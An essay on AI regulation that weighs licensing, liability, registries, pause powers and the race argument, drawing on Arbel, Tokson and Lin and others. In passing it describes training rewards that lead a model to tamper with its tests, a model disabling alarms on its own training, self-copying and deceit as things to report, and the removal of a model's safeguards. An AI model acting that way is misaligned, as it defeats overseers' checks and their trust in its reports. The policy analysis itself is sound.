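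A lawmaker who used the institute's figures for *p* would reject licensing if they expected slow progress (2 per cent) and accept it if they expected rapid progress (10 per cent). The threshold also depends on the size of the disaster, and would fall to about 0.3 per cent if both outcomes in the right-hand column were ten times worse. For a disaster as large as extinction, expected value can therefore justify strict rules even at low probabilities, provided the rules reduce the danger. The professors could make much of their case with expected value instead of maximin.

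Maximin also faces the objection that precautions can create risks of their own. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so trying to guard against all of them would rule out both acting and doing nothing. Winter and Bullock give the example of nuclear power, arguing that rules that made it uneconomic probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution.

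If licensing could delay a cure for a pandemic, and this lowered the worst case under licensing to −1,200, maximin would reject licensing, however unlikely the pandemic. Expected value changes more gradually, in line with the probability of that loss. If the chance of dangerous AI is 5 per cent, and the payoff without licensing stays at 100 when AI supplies the cure in time, licensing remains the better choice until the chance of losing the cure reaches about 1.3 per cent. Gardiner would limit maximin to realistic threats, which would exclude far-fetched stories on both sides. But deciding which threats are realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

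Arbel and colleagues reply that officials could relax the rules in an emergency, such as a lethal pandemic or an approaching asteroid, until the threat had passed. In the example, maximin would then favor licensing if relaxing the rules raised the worst case under licensing above −1,000. That might happen if a finished system were only waiting for approval. Relaxing the rules would help much less if licensing had discouraged years of research, because the system needed might not have been developed.

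Arbel, Tokson and Lin anticipate this problem in a footnote, where they answer that a marginal gain in preparedness against uncertain risks cannot justify avoiding all regulation. That is a sensible cost-benefit judgement, but it gives a possible catastrophe less weight because it is uncertain, and the professors object when sceptics treat AI catastrophe the same way.

They have three other answers to people who would press ahead:

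- **Benefits that bring harms.** AI may create wealth by putting people out of work, for instance, so the gains are smaller than they look. Regulation also need not be a ban, so much of the gain would survive.
- **The value of what already exists.** Preventing extinction can be worth giving up enormous gains, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing without highly capable AI.
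- **A moral duty of caution.** Later generations can speed up if they wish, but nobody can reverse extinction, which would also leave many past sacrifices in vain.

The point about reversibility is the strongest of these. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, although repeal can't help a patient who has already died waiting for a delayed drug. It also matters whether caution in one country makes the world safer. Winter and Bullock doubt this because they expect AI research to continue in authoritarian states.

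### Waiting for information or preparing to act

Some opponents of early regulation agree that the future is uncertain but conclude that governments should wait. In comments to the White House's science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that waiting has "option value" because regulators can observe what goes wrong and then write better rules, whereas acting early may impose burdens that are hard to undo. Meanwhile, agencies would enforce existing law on fraud, discrimination and product safety.

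ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. Congress barred federal safety rules for private human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits this restraint with helping to create a thriving industry.

The precedent supports less waiting than ICLE suggests. Congress delayed detailed rules on spacecraft design, but ICLE itself says the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards to protect the general public. The passengers had also agreed to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. And the Act let regulators step in after a serious incident, so a similar law for AI might have ended the waiting period in July 2026.

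Waiting for more information is worthwhile only if it arrives before the damage occurs. Sunstein points out that regulators would ideally compare the costs and benefits of delay, but that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes this comparison difficult.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare while they wait. They object to licensing and strict precaution in general. Like Dickinson, they doubt that governments can predict how technology will develop, and they think early rules are hard to change. But they also think it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so a state that waits for clear danger before starting will be too late. Under their proposal, "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later. Companies would report on their most advanced models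 and submit to audits, the law would protect whistleblowers, and public bodies would test models. An agency could update the definition of an advanced model without a new statute.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin defend the spending by arguing that if AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted can still be worth the money. They do not apply this reasoning to licensing, because licensing would slow innovation, whereas public spending need not. They also doubt that AI's possible harms are larger than its possible benefits, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

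In the invented example, their plan would score close to 100 if AI is benign, leaving aside the public money. If AI is dangerous, the result depends on whether the government acts in time. Suppose it has an even chance of doing so, and timely action limits the loss to 100, as licensing does. The plan then has a higher expected value than licensing as long as the chance that AI is dangerous is below 6.25 per cent. If the government is 90 per cent likely to act in time, that threshold rises to 25 per cent.

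Much therefore depends on how fast governments can act. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States used its export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension shows that a government can act without a licensing system, but it came after the models' release. Reporting and audits might have exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment before July. Officials would still have needed the power to stop the test, and Winter and Bullock would hold back the strictest powers until the danger was clearer.

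### Whether to use AI at all

The law professor Margot Kaminski criticises risk regulation from the opposite direction. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she accepts that risk regulation suits AI in many ways, because AI's harms are widespread and hard to trace to a cause. But she warns that it comes with "policy baggage". A government that chooses to manage a technology's risks has already decided that people should develop and use it. Regulators then try to improve the system, and may never ask whether anyone should use it. She wants them to look beyond impact assessments, in which an organisation examines a system's likely effects.

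The worked example contains the same assumption, because somebody builds the AI in both rows. If we add a ban that scores 0 whether or not AI would have been benign, the ban becomes the maximin choice, since 0 is better than −100. Licensing has a higher expected value than the ban unless the chance of dangerous AI is above about 41 per cent.

Arbel and colleagues do not want a ban, but if one is among the options, they need a reason other than maximin to reject it. The obvious reason is AI's potential benefits. They partly answer Kaminski's concern, since they would let regulators refuse a licence and they regard self-improving systems as candidates for a ban. To decide which systems to refuse, a regulator would have to weigh the benefits that maximin leaves out.

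## Setting up licensing, liability and international oversight

An official who can refuse a licence needs a procedure for deciding when to do so. Arbel and colleagues do not draft one, but they set out seven principles for domestic law:

1. Regulate AI as a technology and not only through its applications.
2. Require official oversight and approval before anyone develops or deploys a system.
3. Make domestic law fit with international rules, but do not wait for them.
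4. Support alignment research with public money, and perhaps oblige AI companies to invest in it.
5. Use several kinds of regulation, so that the failure of one does not lead to catastrophe.
6. Deal at least with the most obvious routes to harm.
7. Let the states legislate alongside the federal government.

Approval in advance is the most demanding of these measures. Arbel, Tokson and Lin want it because lawsuits and penalties come after the harm is done. Courts are also short of time and money, victims often cannot trace a harm to a wrongdoer, and a fine may be too small to deter a rich company.

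The states' role has since become contested. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, recounts that in May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but in December an executive order created a task force to challenge state laws that obstruct innovation.

### One model through the approval process

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that will write software and operate other programs for its customers. Arbel and colleagues want regulation to cover the system's architecture, objectives, training runs, testing and deployment, because a mistake at any of these stages may be impossible to fix. They leave most of the questions to the regulator, but some are easy to guess.

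The company would file its plans for the architecture before training starts. An official would ask how large the model will be, which tools it will control and whether it will be able to change its own code. But someone must first decide whether the company needs a licence, and Arbel, Tokson and Lin set no threshold. An essay in Lawfare warns that a rule covering only models above a fixed size may soon miss smaller ones that are just as dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests covering a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. Officials could then also ask how it guards its technical secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems. A spending rule would cover a company like OpenAI before it had trained anything, but it would miss the researchers who removed a Meta model's safeguards for $200.

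To assess a model's objectives, the official would ask what behavior the training rewards and how the model could earn the reward without doing the job. If the reward depends on passing software tests, the model might learn to tamper with the tests, much as GenProg deleted its test file. Arbel and colleagues suggest that regulators could require the best alignment practices, but they do not say who would choose those practices.

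Arbel, Tokson and Lin think regulators should treat a mistake OpenAI once made during training as a major accident. The company's researchers were fine-tuning a language model on people's ratings of its text. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so a passage the raters scored at, say, −5 in effect counted as +5. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent language. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

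Since they did notice, checking the finished model was enough to catch this error, and oversight during training would only have caught it sooner. Oversight during training matters more when a model can do damage before it is finished, for instance if it can reach the internet. Even then, an automatic alarm would probably help more than a visiting official. Arbel and colleagues also want regulators to exclude anything that could let a system control how its own training progress is reported. This makes sense, because an alarm is useless if the model can turn it off. They don't settle whether officials would watch a training run live, read the logs afterwards or rely on the company.

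At the testing stage, the company would have to justify the model with evidence that, depending on the system, could cover safety, discrimination, accuracy, transparency, accountability, planning for different scenarios and resilience in a disaster. Arbel, Tokson and Lin give no pass mark for any of these. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) has since explained that a pass mark is hard to set because scores on safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present a more capable model as a safer one. An official who insisted on a certain score might end up favouring the most powerful models.

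The article suggests that firms could need approval for "applying an AI in a new context", which raises the question of who has to apply. A hospital that starts using an AI company's model to schedule operations may need its own licence, and so may thousands of the company's other customers.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin draw much of their thinking on licences from two other legal scholars, Malgieri and Pasquale. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Malgieri and Pasquale would make developers prove that a high-risk system is secure, accurate, appropriate, correctable and free of discrimination before they sell it. They would begin with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, such as systems that affect more than a million people, and would use licence fees to fund the regulators. They also argue against waiting, because Italy banned the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT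 after people had come to rely on them, and the bans distressed many users.

Malgieri and Pasquale would license products in high-risk fields, which is closer to use-based regulation than what Arbel, Tokson and Lin propose. Malgieri and Pasquale's regulator would also have a finished product to examine. An official deciding whether a company may *develop* a model can judge only the plan and the company's record, and would need the power to reconsider once the model exists.

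### Practices to restrict or ban

Arbel and colleagues would restrict or prohibit voice cloning services and deepfake generators, which have some harmless uses in games and films but mostly help people defraud or harass others. They are also ready to ban attempts to develop AI that repeatedly improves itself, modifies its own source code, acts with great autonomy or controls a broad range of physical tools.

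When Arbel, Tokson and Lin wrote, such systems existed only in preliminary versions. Companies now sell autonomous agents as ordinary products, so a ban on "highly autonomous" AI would need a much tighter definition. Self-improvement has become a practical concern too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *How to pace the US frontier* that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

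Arbel, Tokson and Lin are also wary of open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. They accept that small, vetted models help outsiders experiment and work on alignment. But people have retrained large models on racist posts from the forum 4chan and built others to write malware or spam, so they would consider restricting the publication of architectures, weights and even some outputs.

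One reason to restrict a model's outputs is that rivals can use them to train a new model, a method called distillation, even if the original model's weights are secret. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies did this with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### What lawsuits add

Arbel, Tokson and Lin want courts to work alongside the licensing authority. An injured person can sue without waiting for an agency to act, and the lawsuit brings a dangerous system to public notice. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to test their systems, secure their data and learn how their models work before releasing them.

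In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Herbosch explains this standard with American judge Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a test would have cost $1 million and removed a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million loss. The expected loss is $2 million, so skipping the test was negligent. But the victim has to establish those figures, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

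The professors point to scholars who favour strict liability instead, which makes a developer pay for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. These scholars argue that developers are best placed to foresee and prevent the harm, and that fault is especially hard to prove in cases involving AI. Under this rule the developer in the example would face the whole $200 million, so it would have to do the calculation itself. The nonprofit suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would not need to show what the company knew. But no company can pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, so strict liability deters least where the possible disaster is greatest, and approval in advance is most useful in those cases.

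Arbel and colleagues also worry that lawsuits may reveal too much, since court filings can disclose a model's architecture or training methods. They suggest that judges sometimes examine such evidence in private. A judge would then have to choose between keeping those details secret and warning the public, who would learn less from a private hearing.

### Registries and the nuclear agency

The article covers international measures from shared technical standards to treaties. Registries are the most practical, because one country can start one alone. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, which lists about 454,000 studies from more than 200 countries. It began without a treaty, and bodies such as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors later required researchers to register their trials there or in an equivalent registry.

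An AI registry could list developers, their infrastructure suppliers and other large players, and a similar channel could take reports from whistleblowers. Arbel, Tokson and Lin think governments should also hear about laboratory accidents, models that try to copy themselves and cases of deceit. Registries need not be public, since some of this information would help others build dangerous systems. Similar reporting already happens under EU law, where OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the European Commission's AI Office, as Herbosch notes in his article on incident reporting. But a registry contains only what companies choose or manage to report, and somebody has to check those reports.

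For the gravest risks, Altman and others have proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would inspect AI systems, require audits and limit deployment. Arbel and colleagues consider the IAEA a useful precedent, partly because it handles sensitive information without publishing it, but they doubt that AI is similar enough:

- The IAEA oversees states, while private companies do much of the work on AI.
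- Its inspectors look for nuclear material. One of Meta's leading models in 2023 was a file of about 140 gigabytes, small enough to fit on many smartphones. Large data centres are easier to find, but a skilled developer might spread training across several sites.
- The agency's role grew over decades as governments discovered gaps in its oversight, and AI may not allow that much time.

An inspectorate for AI would have to focus on chips and data centres and act before training ended, because a finished model is easy to copy and hide. Countries could also agree on binding duties and enforce them at home. The Council of Europe took this approach in May 2024, when it adopted a convention on AI and human rights that the United States could also sign.

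### Whether a country that regulates loses the race

Many politicians fear that a country that makes its companies wait for approval will fall behind one that doesn't. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which rests on the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance.

In 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argued that the United States had room to regulate AI because most advanced research took place there and in China, with less in Europe, and both China and the EU were already regulating AI more actively. American legislation would also show other governments that the United States was serious about an agreement. In the meantime, Congress could restrict investment in foreign AI companies or tighten the limits on chip exports that the Biden administration had introduced in 2022. However, the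 Chinese and EU rules don't cover military AI, so the comparison offers little reassurance to anyone worried about it.

In their 2026 essay, Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race to lose, because competition in AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. A lead is also hard to keep. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason before answering, and said little about how it worked. Rivals could still see from the release that the approach was worth copying, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and skills that are difficult to copy. They add that racing is itself dangerous, because it encourages developers to skip safety work and armies to hand decisions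 to machines.

If rivals copy American models so quickly, regulation in the United States may slow them down too. Lifland and colleagues argue that the American models Chinese companies could copy or steal would then be less capable. This effect shrinks as Chinese companies make their own discoveries, and Arbel and Tokson think o1 made such discoveries easier.

The o1 example shows that a lead can be short, but a country with a much better hacking tool could do a great deal of damage in four months. AI that improves itself is the hardest case for the essay, because a small lead might grow. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, since they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, they can still argue that a system nobody knows how to align endangers the country that builds it first. That argument is strong as long as alignment remains unsolved, and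 it supports testing before deployment whatever China does.

### Expertise, capture and outdated rules

Licensing would fail if officials could not tell a good application from a bad one. AI companies generally know more than regulators and have more money, a point also made in the Lawfare essay on size thresholds. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps, because officials can refuse an application that leaves a question unanswered, but somebody still has to judge the answers. One proposal, in a separate Lawfare essay, is to borrow a model from finance, where an industry body called FINRA regulates brokers under federal supervision. Such a body could draw on the companies' experts, but the companies would also gain influence over the rules.

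Dickinson fears that influence, and he relies on two classic works of economics. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Mancur Olson explained that the public rarely stops them because a favourable rule brings large gains to each of a few companies, while the losses are spread over millions of people who each lose too little to organise. Licensing is especially open to this kind of influence, since a large company can spread the cost of an application over many customers and a start-up cannot. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer adds that companies that depend on official favour put their effort into pleasing politicians.

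The seven principles offer some protection against regulatory capture, though Arbel, Tokson and Lin do not present them that way. A company that captured a federal agency would still face state legislatures and juries. Regulating the largest developers first, as Malgieri and Pasquale suggest, would also delay the burden on small competitors.

Dickinson also worries that rules become outdated because agencies find changing them too slow and legally risky. Agencies instead issue informal guidance, which is harder for voters and courts to control. The thresholds and tests that put Arbel, Tokson and Lin's broad principles into practice will go out of date quickly, even though the principles will not.

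Herbosch suggests a way to reduce this problem. He is criticising the EU's AI Act and the proposed ban on state laws, not Arbel and colleagues' article, but his conclusion conflicts with theirs because he opposes sweeping regimes. He prefers to add a few procedural duties to existing law, such as documenting a model's performance and keeping test records. These duties cost companies relatively little, help victims prove their cases and keep regulators informed as the technology changes, but they would not stop a developer from going ahead with a dangerous model. A legislature could still start by requiring records from all large developers, then use what it learned to decide which models need approval.

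### Voluntary measures and Arbel's later proposals

Some of these ideas already exist in voluntary form. Koonin, in a Hoover Institution paper, mentions a framework for evaluating models that a presidential order set up in June 2026, though companies can decline the evaluation. He adds that senior economic advisers have argued for releasing the most advanced models only after they are shown to be safe, which would come close to the approval before deployment that Arbel and colleagues want.

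AI companies also check their own models. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, OpenAI assesses its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities before release. A licensing authority could require similar tests. But OpenAI conducts its own reviews and can change the procedure, whereas a licensed developer would need the authority's consent. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants AI companies' decisions to serve the public interest, which a company's own review cannot guarantee.

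Arbel has also looked for measures that could pass without a fight over mandates, and in *Catalytic Regulation* he proposes that governments reward safety. Companies would get tax credits for safety research, modelled on the credits that drew drug makers to rare diseases after 1983. Customers would pay less tax if they bought certified systems, and safer developers would have priority for government contracts. He also suggests a presidential medal and patents that let inventors of safety techniques charge modest royalties. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and delivered 1 or 2 per cent, so even a rich company might give safety more computing power if this were subsidised.

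These incentives put the principle on alignment research into practice, and they may produce the tests that a licensing authority lacks. As with licensing, an official who certifies a system for a tax credit has to decide what counts as safe, but a mistake does less harm because an uncertified system stays on the market. Arbel acknowledges that companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work, but he thinks a modest subsidy would not be worth an elaborate scheme to obtain it. A subsidy that small may not change much research either.

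In April 2026, he justified this approach by the lack of political support for mandates. Political support has grown somewhat since then. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the new Congress want strict AI laws, though any bill would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation.

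Arbel has also argued for a stronger power, a government right to pause AI, in an essay for AI Frontiers, *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*. He thinks nationalisation would do more harm than good, and that narrower powers, including this one, could deal with catastrophic risk. The US government can already interrupt AI services, but only crudely. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how its intervention took two of the country's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days in June.

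A pause power would burden developers less than licensing, because they could go ahead until an official objected. But the official would need to know when to object. OpenAI says it did not learn of the attack on Hugging Face until days later, so a regulator with this power would have had no reason to use it in July unless the law had also required the company to monitor its agents and report what they did.
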